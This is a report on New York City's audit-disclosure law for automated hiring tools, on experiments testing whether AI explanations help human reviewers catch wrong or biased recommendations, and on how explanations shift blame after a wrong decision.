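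Employers' replies to the emails showed how much discretion the definition gives them to decide whether the law covers them. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company prefaced its published audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered. It may have been complying just to be safe, so even published audits don't reliably identify the employers that the law covers.

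On average, the students clicked through 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit. Employers had put the documents in website footers and lists of frequently asked questions, and among privacy policies and diversity statements. Most of the documents that students thought were audits were something else. The students were studying communication and information science and had an hour's training, so an ordinary applicant would probably do worse. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent those that recruit for, say, warehouses or shops.

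### Why an employer might keep an audit to itself

Wright and colleagues also found that only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Hiring tools may really be that fair, but Wright and colleagues report that auditors said many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, violate the rule. The auditors were among 16 experts whom Groves and colleagues interviewed between July and December 2023. Several auditors also had clients that had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it.

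Employers have a rational motive not to disclose. The fine for a first violation of Local Law 144 is at most $500, and the city can impose it only if it notices the violation. A published impact ratio of 0.7 is evidence that a federal regulator or a rejected applicant's lawyer can use in a much more expensive case. An employer's lawyers may therefore advise it to break the disclosure law to reduce its risk under discrimination law. Wright and colleagues knew of one employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. The employer did not answer their questions, and it may have removed the audit because it had stopped using the tool.

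Groves and colleagues identified other weaknesses. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, disagreed about what makes an auditor legitimate, and took on four different roles, offering different services in each. Their clients needed a report, but the law gave auditors no authority to make anyone fix a problem.

Interviews with 16 people cannot measure how many audits employers have withheld, and some auditors who had published reports did not take part. Auditors also have a commercial interest in stricter auditing laws. But they are among the few people who see unpublished audits, and their account fits the suspiciously good results that Wright and colleagues found in the published ones.

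### What 116 published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Two of the six researchers worked for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, but the team has published its data and code so others can check the results.

The city kept no central collection of audits, so the team spent hundreds of hours over about 18 months looking for them. They searched employers' careers pages, job adverts and privacy policies, used search engines, and compared their list with those of other researchers. When they found a report on an auditor's website, they looked there for more. Some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so the team saved permanent copies. One report disappeared before they could verify it, so they had to drop it.

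The search found 44 reports from only 31 organisations, containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. The team found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. The gap between the two figures does not measure violations, because not all such software falls under the law and not all of those companies hire in New York.

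#### Missing and invented data

In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing. Several audits lacked this information for well over half of the applicants, so their figures describe only a minority of the people the software assessed.

Three quarters of the reports used historical data from real applicants, and 16% used test data, which the rules allow when there is too little historical data for a meaningful result. The source was unclear in the remaining 9%. Some of the test data was worthless. In at least one case, the auditor had produced fake scores with a random number generator, and such scores come out much the same for every group however biased the real software is. Another set of test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

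An auditor can pool historical data from several employers that use the same tool, and readers usually can't tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the audit report. For example, reports that four employers posted about tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to include results from the same analyses. In a pooled audit, the figures might reflect the practices of companies with different jobs, applicants and passing scores from those of the employer an applicant is considering.

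Many reports also lacked basic facts. In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date the employer first used the tool, although the law requires employers to disclose it. In 62%, they could not tell which jobs the tool was for.

#### Results against the four-fifths rule

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, the software selected a non-White group at less than four-fifths of the rate for White applicants. The rest had no clear pattern.

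This figure is not directly comparable with the nine low ratios out of 386 in the earlier study, because it counts audits rather than ratios. One audit can contain a dozen or more ratios, so a small share of low ratios can be spread across a large share of audits. Gerchick and colleagues also had a larger and later sample. Some low ratios probably arise by chance in small groups, and auditors are allowed to leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This removes some meaningless numbers, but it also means that the results often omit Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

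No ratio should exceed 1, because the denominator is the selection rate of the most selected group. But 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio that did, because auditors interpreted the rule differently, mostly over which groups could serve as the comparison.

To see how much the missing applicants might matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the best and worst case for each group. If *x* is the number of applicants with missing information, the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

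selected ÷ (applied + *x*) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + *x*) ÷ (applied + *x*)

The lower limit is the group's selection rate if all the missing people belonged to the group and the software rejected them. The upper limit is the rate if the software selected them instead. In the earlier example, the rate for women would lie between 40/120 and 60/120. Dividing by the men's rate of 0.5 gives an impact ratio between 0.67 and 1.

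With this method, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. This figure is deliberately extreme, because the missing applicants are very unlikely to have all belonged to one group. When Gerchick and colleagues instead assumed that the missing people had the same mix of race and sex as everyone else, the share fell to 28%. The calculation shows that many of the published ratios are too uncertain to support a claim that a tool is fair, but neither figure is an estimate of how many tools discriminate.

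Some companies made such claims anyway. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, although the public version of the audit did not appear to include the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this firm had failed a tool. An applicant who managed to find one of these reports could easily trust the software more than the evidence justified.

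### What the regulator did with the audits

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, concluded in a December 2025 review that DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 was "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's summary, DCWP had identified one problem in the audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material.

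The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell and the ACLU had published, as Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. All of them had therefore posted an audit, and employers that had made some effort to comply got more scrutiny than those that had posted nothing. The 17 problems, which concerned such things as the quality of the audits, the data and the auditors' independence, were potential violations that nobody had yet established, and the total does not mean that 17 companies were at fault.

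DCWP relied mainly on complaints, and it received very few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's hotline, three quarters of their calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

DCWP replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread violations and that its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and another in part, promising better handling of complaints, more technical help and closer reading of audits. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Its lack of evidence is therefore little reassurance that employers are complying. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave DCWP no power to start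 its own investigations, but according to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that it has this power and rarely uses it.

Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would gain from tougher enforcement. Gerchick and colleagues traced all the reports with unexplained duplicate results to DCI. But Timko and Schmidt's account agrees with DLA Piper's on the points that both cover.

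Enforcement may be changing. Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner in early 2026, and the city has increased the agency's budget and staff. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that his strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the agency contacts them. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees. These developments are weaker evidence of change than a fine for a missing audit would be.

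### Public registers of government algorithms

Governments that publish lists of their own algorithms have had the same problem. New York City reports every year on the algorithmic tools its agencies use. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that another audit by the State Comptroller found that the city had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023. The city still relies on agencies to report their own tools. A spokesperson replied that the March 2026 report listed a record number of tools, which might mean that agencies are reporting more honestly or that they are using more AI.

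The Netherlands has a better measurement of disclosure. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 public organisations what AI they were using or trying out. They listed 433 systems, of which only about 5% were in the country's public algorithm register. Most of these omissions were not violations, because publication was not yet a general legal duty. The Court of Audit could calculate this percentage because it asked the organisations for a full list rather than relying on what they had published, and nobody has done this for private employers in New York.

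In 2024, the British government required central departments to use its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing algorithms to the public. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that the public website held only 33 records in January 2025. The total has probably grown since. As in New York, the figure is hard to judge without knowing how many records there should have been.

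These registers also suggest that fear of lawsuits only partly explains why private companies disclose little. Government departments have no share price to protect, and they too publish little when nobody checks.

### Whether disclosure led to sanctions or changes

There is very little evidence that any employer has been penalised for breaking Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published their study in 2025. Timko and Schmidt, summarising the Comptroller's review, describe enforcement actions as rare and add that DCWP did not check whether companies had fixed their problems. Neither source names an employer that paid a fine. People who have sued over hiring software, as in *Mobley v. Workday*, have relied on general discrimination law.

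The disclosures made the regulator, DCWP, answer for its conduct. Employers posted audits, researchers collected them, DCWP reviewed the collection, and the Comptroller reviewed DCWP's work and publicly criticised it. DCWP then had to explain itself and promise improvements. In Bovens's terms, DCWP faced a forum that could question and judge it, while the employers mostly did not.

There is slightly more evidence that employers changed their practices. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City, though it still used them elsewhere. Whether this helped applicants depends on how its human recruiters behave. The law does not require employers to measure bias in human decisions, so neither job seekers nor researchers can compare it with bias in automated tools. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports for 2023 but could find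 a 2024 successor for only 13 of them. The other employers may have dropped their tools, skipped the audit or posted it where it was hard to find.

Wright and colleagues nevertheless defend the law. They think it is most likely to help by making employers measure what their tools do, discuss the results internally and consider whether they need the tools at all. Before 2023, outsiders could see very little of how commercial hiring software treated different groups. Critics now have more than a hundred audits to examine, and they have made specific proposals for better ones. Even the audits that were kept private give this defence some support, because the employers who paid for them now know something about their software that they might never have checked.

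However, employers can keep that knowledge private. DLA Piper suggests that they consider having outside lawyers conduct a "privileged review" of their audits, and legal privilege usually lets a client withhold such advice from its opponents in court. An employer could then learn that its software disadvantages a group. It might fix the problem, which would be a real benefit, but if it didn't, no regulator, court or applicant could hold it to account.

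Researchers have proposed fairly simple ways to establish how many employers should be publishing audits. Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how much weight an employer says it gives the result. Gerchick and colleagues would make employers register an audit with the regulator before using a tool, and the regulator would publish all the audits in one place. An applicant could then look up an employer and would have grounds for a complaint if she found that it used a tool without an audit. Employers would probably object to the cost, and small ones might stop using such software. Neither change would stop an employer from using a biased tool. To prevent that, the city would also have to set a limit on the impact ratio or make sure that the agencies enforcing discrimination law read the audits.

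## Giving explanations to managers who review AI recommendations

An employer that has posted its audit and notified its applicants still relies on its HR manager to stop a bad rejection. The AI Act's oversight rules also rely partly on human reviewers. Baum and colleagues argued that the manager could stop bad rejections if she saw the reasons behind a score as well as the score itself. Researchers have tested this idea by asking people to review AI recommendations, some of them wrong, with and without explanations, and the results are mostly disappointing.

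A reviewer can follow wrong advice, which is called overreliance, or override right advice. An explanation that only makes her more likely to agree with the software will lead her to follow more wrong advice and override less right advice. If the software is usually right, her overall accuracy will rise even though she catches fewer of its errors. Average accuracy therefore can't show whether an explanation helps people tell right advice from wrong, so researchers have to measure accuracy separately for each.

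### More agreement, whether or not the advice is right

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2026 experiment with 240 adults in Germany and Austria who had experience of buying or assessing used cars. Each participant looked at 16 used-car listings, with photographs and technical details, and decided whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. The AI model GPT-5.1 gave advice on every listing, and half of the participants also saw a short written explanation of the advice. Three automotive experts had independently determined the right answers, and the researchers chose listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time.

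Participants given explanations followed right advice 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% for those without. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Overall, explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.9 percentage points. This gain came from people agreeing more often with advice that was usually right, with no sign that they got better at spotting errors.

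The participants were poor at knowing when to disagree with the AI. Overall, they overrode right advice in 20.8% of decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%, so overriding did more harm than good. Even the most accurate group got only 67% of its decisions right, and would have got 75% right by always following the AI. Deferring more was therefore sensible for these participants, but it is less obviously sensible for an HR manager whose job is to catch the cases the AI gets wrong.

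Mishra and colleagues also gave some participants two extra pieces of advice, one based only on the photographs and one based only on the technical details. Participants became more likely to follow the overall advice when the two agreed, but did not respond to disagreement. The researchers had chosen the listings so that agreement had no bearing on whether the overall advice was right. Across all listings, this greater transparency about how the system reached its answer reduced the rate at which participants overrode wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%.

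The type of explanation can also matter. In an earlier experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants followed wrong recommendations 62.0% of the time without an explanation, 62.5% with a feature attribution, and 70.9% when the explanation was a prediction of how things would turn out. Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis which found that AI advice improved people's performance but explanations brought no further improvement on average.

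*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), which tracked where participants looked while they considered AI advice about a shift plan, suggests one reason. Participants welcomed the explanations, and several said that explanations made them more willing to act on the advice. However, explanations did not significantly change how much advice they accepted or how confident they felt. Their attention moved from the shift plan to the explanation, and they seem to have read the explanation instead of checking the plan. An HR manager with ten minutes for each file could easily do the same, reading the AI's explanation instead of the applicant's CV.

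### Written reasons for rejecting ideas

The experiment that most resembles a real screening job took place at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for ventures with a social purpose. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, had 72 experts and 156 community volunteers screen 48 real entries to a 2024 competition on global health. The screeners decided whether each entry should go through to the next round. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions: working alone, receiving a pass or fail recommendation from the AI model GPT-4, or receiving the same recommendation with a written rationale.

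Screeners who received AI advice, with or without a rationale, were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry than those working alone. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on a matter of opinion, screeners who saw its rationale followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often than those who saw only the verdict. The rationale made no significant difference when the reason for rejection was a factual criterion. Experts were swayed as easily as the volunteers.

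It is less clear whether the extra compliance did any harm, because the findings have changed between versions of the paper. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a conference version covering 3,002 screening decisions, reports that people screened better with either kind of AI advice than alone, and that explained advice was no better than unexplained advice. Heather Wright's article for the trade publication iStart, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), quotes a newer version in which only the unexplained advice improved decisions. In that version, the rationales led screeners to reject more of the entries that an independent expert panel would have let through. The versions differ on whether explained advice is better than none, but in both of them adding explanations increased compliance without improving decisions.

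The expert panel is a reasonable standard, but it may have been wrong in some cases, since nobody knows which of the rejected ventures would have succeeded. GPT-4 wrote the rationales in the same way as it writes any other text, and Lane and colleagues point out that they are plausible stories rather than descriptions of how the model reached its verdict. The result is therefore mainly a reason to be wary of explanations in fluent prose. A bare list of numbers may be less persuasive, though it may also be less useful. Employers are likely to see more fluent explanations, because a language model can write a paragraph about every applicant at almost no cost.

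### Whether reviewers notice a biased system

Hiring software that marks down women makes a pattern of mistakes, whereas wrong advice about a car concerns only that car. Each hiring rejection may look reasonable to a manager who sees it alone.

The largest study of this problem, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), comes from the European Commission's research centre. Its participants were 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. The HR professionals chose whom to hire from 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers, and the HR professionals earned more if the person they picked had done more sums. The bankers chose whom to lend to and earned more if the borrower had returned more money in an experimental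 game.

A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI system, which ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" system, which used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make participants with the generic system more cautious than those with the fair system. Both groups followed their AI system to about the same limited extent. Even when one applicant had a clearly higher grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. This was still enough to change who got hired. Professionals deciding without AI slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared among those using the fair system, while those using the generic system discriminated against women. The fair system did not remove preferences about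 nationality.

This is strong evidence that putting a professional in charge does not neutralise a biased system. But the study does not measure the effect of explanations, because everyone who received AI advice also saw how the system had graded each characteristic. It shows only that discrimination can survive when the explanation displays it. A recruiter using the generic system could see a double minus next to "Female" and still be influenced by the overall grade.

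The payment scheme may have contributed to this. Most participants would have earned more by always following the AI, whichever version they had, so the researchers were in effect paying some of them to discriminate. Employers do the same when they reward managers for results and do nothing further to ensure fairness. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

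#### Counterfactuals that hide the bias

Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, varied whether participants received an explanation. They asked online participants to act as hiring managers and choose one candidate from each pair, shown with photographs and scores for experience, education, references and soft skills. Participants made 20 choices alone, 20 with AI recommendations and 20 more alone. When a pair included a man and a woman, the supposed AI always recommended the man to some participants and always the woman to others. Half of the participants also received a counterfactual explanation, such as that the AI would have recommended the other candidate if her education score had been higher.

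The analysis covered 294 people. When the candidates had similar qualifications, participants followed the recommendation about 70% of the time, and the explanations made no significant difference. Only eight people mentioned any bias when asked whether they had noticed anything about the tool. The question was optional, so others may have noticed bias without reporting it, but about two thirds of participants wrote a substantive comment. Many of them had tried to work out the system's logic and decided that it favoured education, soft skills or the candidate on the left.

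Participants had little chance of getting it right from the explanations, because the explanations were false. The researchers' program picked the winner by gender and then looked for a qualification on which the loser had scored lower, so a better education score would not have changed the decision. The experiment tests fairwashing and provides little evidence about honest counterfactuals. The result should still worry employers, because a manager usually cannot tell whether an explanation is honest.

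Surprisingly, in the last 20 choices, people who had seen unexplained recommendations now leaned towards the gender the AI had favoured, while people who had seen explanations leaned the other way. Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations provoked some resistance, perhaps without people realising it. This analysis used only 130 participants, in four groups of between 31 and 37, so it needs repeating. Employers would also have little reason to aim for a new preference for the opposite gender.

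#### Women's colleges and gaps in employment

Honest explanations can reveal bias if it is obvious enough. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 350 American laypeople to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. The AI system predicted on-time repayment for women about two thirds as often as for men. One version of the system used gender directly. The other had no data on gender but penalised applicants who had attended women's colleges, which made college a proxy, meaning a feature that stands in for a protected characteristic. Some participants saw a bar chart of feature attributions as an explanation, and others got no explanation.

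The chart helped people recognise that the system was unfair when one of the bars was labelled "gender", but not when the bar was labelled "university". In both versions, participants who saw the chart predicted success for fewer women than participants who didn't. Oddly, then, the gender version made people more aware of the unfairness but also less fair themselves. Some written comments suggest that participants may have used the chart to justify the system's prediction. People who had seen a women's college marked down remarked that the applicant hadn't gone to a good college.

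After ten applications, Goyal and colleagues told participants that the system had failed the four-fifths rule. They also told some participants in the proxy version which colleges were mostly female. Participants who had both this disclosure and the chart then predicted success for more women, and the gap between the sexes narrowed. But their decisions were no fairer than those of participants who had neither. The disclosure had roughly undone the harm from the explanations. One participant was unmoved and wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

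The study has weaknesses. The researchers added made-up genders and universities to real loan records, and the disclosure always came in the second half, when participants had also had more practice. However, participants were fairer than the AI alone in every condition, so the human review did help.

The gap in the rejected applicant's employment can stand in for sex, as the women's colleges did. A manager who reads "employment gap: minus 22 points" sees no mention of sex and could easily think the gap a sound business reason. To suspect a problem, she would need to know that women have more such gaps and, ideally, that the software selects women less often.

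### The parole experiment

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, November 2026) reports a more encouraging result. It tested explanations that describe the system's bias rather than its reasons for a particular output. A chart showed how strongly the AI supposedly discriminated by race, in which direction, and which features were responsible. Forty-eight American laypeople decided whether to grant parole to people whose profiles were adapted from criminal records. Each made some decisions alone, some with AI advice, and some with both AI advice and the chart.

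The researchers measured fairness by the gaps in a participant's accuracy between men and women and between Black and White candidates. Both gaps were less than half as large with the chart as when people decided alone. Overall accuracy barely changed. Participants agreed with the AI 56.6% of the time with the chart and 58.9% without it, not a significant difference.

The gaps are hard to compare because participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with plain advice and 32 with the chart. One more mistake about women than about men produces a gap of 25 points when someone judges four of each, but only about 6 points when they judge 16 of each. The last row of the table shows the average gap for someone who has a 60% chance of being right about each person, man or woman.

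| | Alone | AI advice | AI advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Overall accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Accuracy gap between the sexes | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Accuracy gap between the races | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Gap expected from chance alone | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers would not distort the results. But every gap they observed is about the size expected by chance, or smaller, and the gaps shrink at about the expected rate too. The title's claim may be true, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. Repeating it with the same number of decisions in each condition would be cheap.

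Another result is harder to explain by the number of decisions. When participants decided alone, 45% of the candidates they denied parole had reoffended, compared with 53% when they had AI advice and 63% when they had the chart. Since overall accuracy did not improve, they presumably also released more people who went on to reoffend. It is unclear why the chart would have had this effect, because the researchers had generated its contents with random numbers and balanced the AI's advice so that it gave no help. At most, the chart could have reminded people to be careful. It also made the system significantly harder to use.

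### When an explanation is more likely to help

The explanations that did the least harm gave reviewers something they could check. In the MIT Solve experiment, the written rationales swayed screeners on matters of opinion but not matters of fact. When the AI recommended rejecting an entry on factual grounds, screeners who clicked more on the recommendation were more likely to overrule it, especially if it came with a rationale. Nobody assigned them to click more, so they may have been more sceptical to begin with. But the pattern fits earlier research cited by Mishra and colleagues, in which people's reliance on AI depended more on whether they could verify a claim themselves than on whether they had an explanation.

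In hiring, a manager can easily verify that "the applicant lacks a forklift licence", but not that "the applicant seems unlikely to thrive in a fast-moving team", which a well-written paragraph can make sound like a finding. The employment gap is somewhere in between. The manager can confirm from the CV that the applicant was out of work for three years, but that shows only that the software read the dates correctly. The employer has to decide, as a matter of policy, whether a three-year gap should lower anyone's score by 22 points before the manager can call the score wrong. The HR professionals in the Commission's study asked for this sort of guidance.

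An explanation can also help when the reviewer has information that the software lacks. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) found in an experiment that explanations improved participants' decisions when they complemented the participants' private information. The HR manager might know from the covering letter that the applicant spent the three years raising a child. If she sees that the gap drove the score, she can take the reason for the gap into account when she judges the score. Participants in the experiment undervalued such explanations, though, so people may not ask for them even when they would be useful.

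Telling reviewers about a known bias has had mixed results. It helped in the lending study, where participants also learned which colleges were a proxy for gender. The HR and banking professionals were warned too, but still followed the generic system as often as others followed the fair one, although nobody tested how they would have behaved without the warning. One difference is that the professionals earned money for picking high performers. Chan found that financial incentives affect whether people look at explanations at all. Participants in the main experiment acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans. When explanations showed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, they were more likely to override it. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they still asked for the AI's predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided explanations less when these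 were purely financial, which suggests that they did not want to find out about discrimination.

Recruiters who are paid for speed or for the later performance of new staff may therefore not open the explanation. Their employer can log how often they do. Making the explanation compulsory would ensure that it appears on the screen, but it might still not change recruiters' minds.

Expertise has been only a limited safeguard. At MIT Solve, experts and volunteers reacted to the rationales in the same way. DHInsights (2026), a health technology site, reports on a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care doctors and laypeople diagnosed skin lesions from images. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy, but the doctors' confidence matched their correctness better. This modest benefit is potentially useful, because a doctor who knows when she is unsure can ask a colleague. It also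 shows why results from laypeople, who made up the samples in the lending and parole studies, may not apply to people who do the job every day.

Kuhl and Bush cite an earlier clinical study by Lee and Chew in which counterfactual explanations reduced overreliance by 21% compared with feature attributions. This comparison doesn't show that either kind of explanation was better than none. Another approach is to make agreeing with the AI slightly harder, for example by having the manager record her own view before she sees the score. According to Mishra and colleagues, such methods reduce overreliance but require more effort from people.

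### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The experiments' results differ enough that an employer can't use them to predict how explanations will work with its own software and staff. It can run its own test by giving reviewers old files in which it has planted some wrong recommendations.

In an invented example, an employer takes 200 past applications for which a panel of experienced recruiters has agreed on the right outcome. The AI recommendation matches the panel's view in 180 of them. In the other 20 it is wrong, either because the software made a real mistake or because the employer altered the recommendation. Two similar groups of managers, who don't know which recommendations are wrong, review the files and flag any they think are. One group sees only the recommendations, and the other also sees explanations. The files are copies of closed cases, so no applicant loses a job because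 of the test.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong files caught, out of 20 | 12 | 9 |
| Right files flagged by mistake, out of 180 | 18 | 9 |
| Hit rate | 60% | 45% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 5% |
| Files judged correctly, out of 200 | 174 | 180 |
| Sensitivity index | 1.53 | 1.52 |

The hit rate is the share of wrong files that the managers catch, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right files that they flag by mistake. With explanations, the managers judge 180 files correctly instead of 174, but they miss three more wrong files. If those files were wrongful rejections, three more people have lost a chance at a job. An employer that looked only at the number of files judged correctly might announce that explanations had made its managers more accurate.

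The sensitivity index, which psychologists call *d′* ("d-prime"), separates the ability to tell right from wrong from the general willingness to object:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, higher percentages become positive and lower ones negative. Without explanations, *z*(60%) is 0.25 and *z*(10%) is −1.28, a difference of 1.53. With explanations, the difference is 1.52. A value of 0 would mean that managers flagged right and wrong files equally often, and larger values mean that they were better at telling the two apart.

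The two results are practically identical. Managers with explanations defer more to the software and are no better at finding its mistakes. The employer could probably have got the same result without explanations by telling managers to object less often. If the explanations had worked, the hit rate would have risen without a matching rise in false alarms, or false alarms would have fallen without a matching fall in the hit rate.

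If overriding wrong advice counts as a hit and overriding right advice as a false alarm, the same formula gives about 0.27 without explanations and 0.35 with them for the used-car experiment. The value with explanations is slightly better, but the researchers found no significant difference between the effects of explanations on right and wrong advice. Both values are very low, which fits the fact that participants tended to override the AI at the wrong moments.

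#### How many errors, and of what kind

With only 20 wrong files, the difference between catching 12 and catching 9 could easily be due to chance. The employer would need about 170 reviews of wrong files in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 60% to 45%, and more if the same few managers did all the reviews. A large company could collect these over several months, and a small one could ask its vendor to pool tests from many customers, as vendors already do for bias audits.

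The planted errors should resemble the ones that the employer fears. A misread date or a missing qualification is easy to plant, but managers will probably catch more of those than of subtler errors, so a test made up only of such mistakes would overstate how well they catch errors. To check for bias, the employer can include pairs of files that are alike except for the applicant's sex or a gap in employment, and give the two files in each pair to different managers. If managers accept more low scores for women than for equally qualified men, they are passing on the software's bias, even if no single decision looks wrong. The hiring experiment with the false counterfactuals suggests that few reviewers would notice this from their own files.

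The results can also help the managers. A recruiter rarely finds out what happened to the people she rejected, so she can approve bad recommendations for years without knowing it. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of its own study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. A planted error is one of the few cases in which an employer can tell managers for certain that they missed something.

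A test in which one file in ten is wrong will probably make reviewers look more alert than they are in practice. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research in which the pay needed to keep reviewers checking consistently rises sharply as errors become rarer, because checking takes effort and the outputs are almost always right. Some organisations might rationally prefer a less reliable system because it keeps reviewers alert. It would be cheaper to keep planting a few errors in everyday work, at roughly the rate at which real ones occur, and to correct each one before it reaches an applicant. The employer would then know how often its managers catch mistakes when they don't think anyone is testing them.

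## Deciding who is responsible after a wrong decision

Even well-trained managers will let some wrong rejections through. When someone discovers one, people have to decide whether the vendor, the employer, the manager or even the software is responsible. Supporters of explanations expect them to help with this too, because someone who knows why the applicant scored 41 should find it easier to tell who was at fault.

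Perceived responsibility is an opinion about who is to blame, such as the applicant's view that the vendor is at fault or the manager's feeling that the software made the decision. Enforceable responsibility exists when someone with power, such as a court, a regulator or a boss, can make a person or organisation answer for the decision. Either can exist without the other. Under the GDPR, the employer has to answer the applicant's request even if she thinks only the vendor is at fault, and a manager who feels terrible about a rejection may never be asked to explain it.

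The experiments on this subject measure perceived responsibility. It still matters, because it affects whom people complain about and possibly how carefully reviewers check.

### How explanations affect blame

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three online experiments with 1,153 Americans in total. In the first, 209 participants read about a company whose AI system rejected Taylor, an applicant for a software developer job. Some read that the system gave no explanation. Others read that it had rejected Taylor because she lacked the necessary experience, or because she was a woman. Participants then rated, from 0 to 6, how much blame the AI system, its developer and the company using it deserved.

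People who read the explanation about experience blamed the developer, the company and the AI system about as much as people who read no explanation. The openly sexist explanation made participants blame the developer much more and the company somewhat more, but it did not make them blame the AI system more.

The other two experiments, with 406 and 538 participants, were about a hospital whose AI system classified an emergency patient as non-critical. In some stories the patient died after waiting eight hours, and in others a doctor eventually saw her and prescribed medication. The third experiment included versions in which the system discriminated by race when assessing kidney failure. Doctors may legally take race into account in some decisions about kidney disease, so this was an explanation that a hospital might really give. The results were similar across the three experiments:

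| Change in the story | Blame of the AI system | Blame of the developer | Blame of the user (company or hospital) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain explanation instead of none | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Openly discriminatory explanation | No clear change | Largest increase | Smaller increase |
| Patient dies instead of receiving medication | Small increase | Small increase | Largest increase |

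The evidence that plain explanations had no effect is fairly convincing. About two thirds of the participants read either a plain explanation or none, which gave the combined experiments roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, so a larger effect would probably have shown up. But the explanations were all short and written in everyday language, and a chart or a counterfactual might have a different effect. An early study that Lima and colleagues cite found that people blamed users less when a machine explained its mistake.

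In these experiments, blame depended on the reason the explanation gave. This is partly good news for supporters of transparency, because an honest explanation of a discriminatory decision directs more blame at the people behind it. But the organisation usually writes the explanation. Lima and colleagues had argued in an earlier paper that this lets developers shift perceived responsibility away from themselves, for example by giving a harmless reason instead of the discriminatory one.

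The experiments partly support that argument. Participants who read that Taylor lacked experience blamed the developer less than those who read that the system had rejected her for being a woman. But they blamed the developer no less than those who read no explanation, so a company with something to hide could do just as well by saying nothing. If the company has to give an explanation, it has a reason to find one that sounds harmless.

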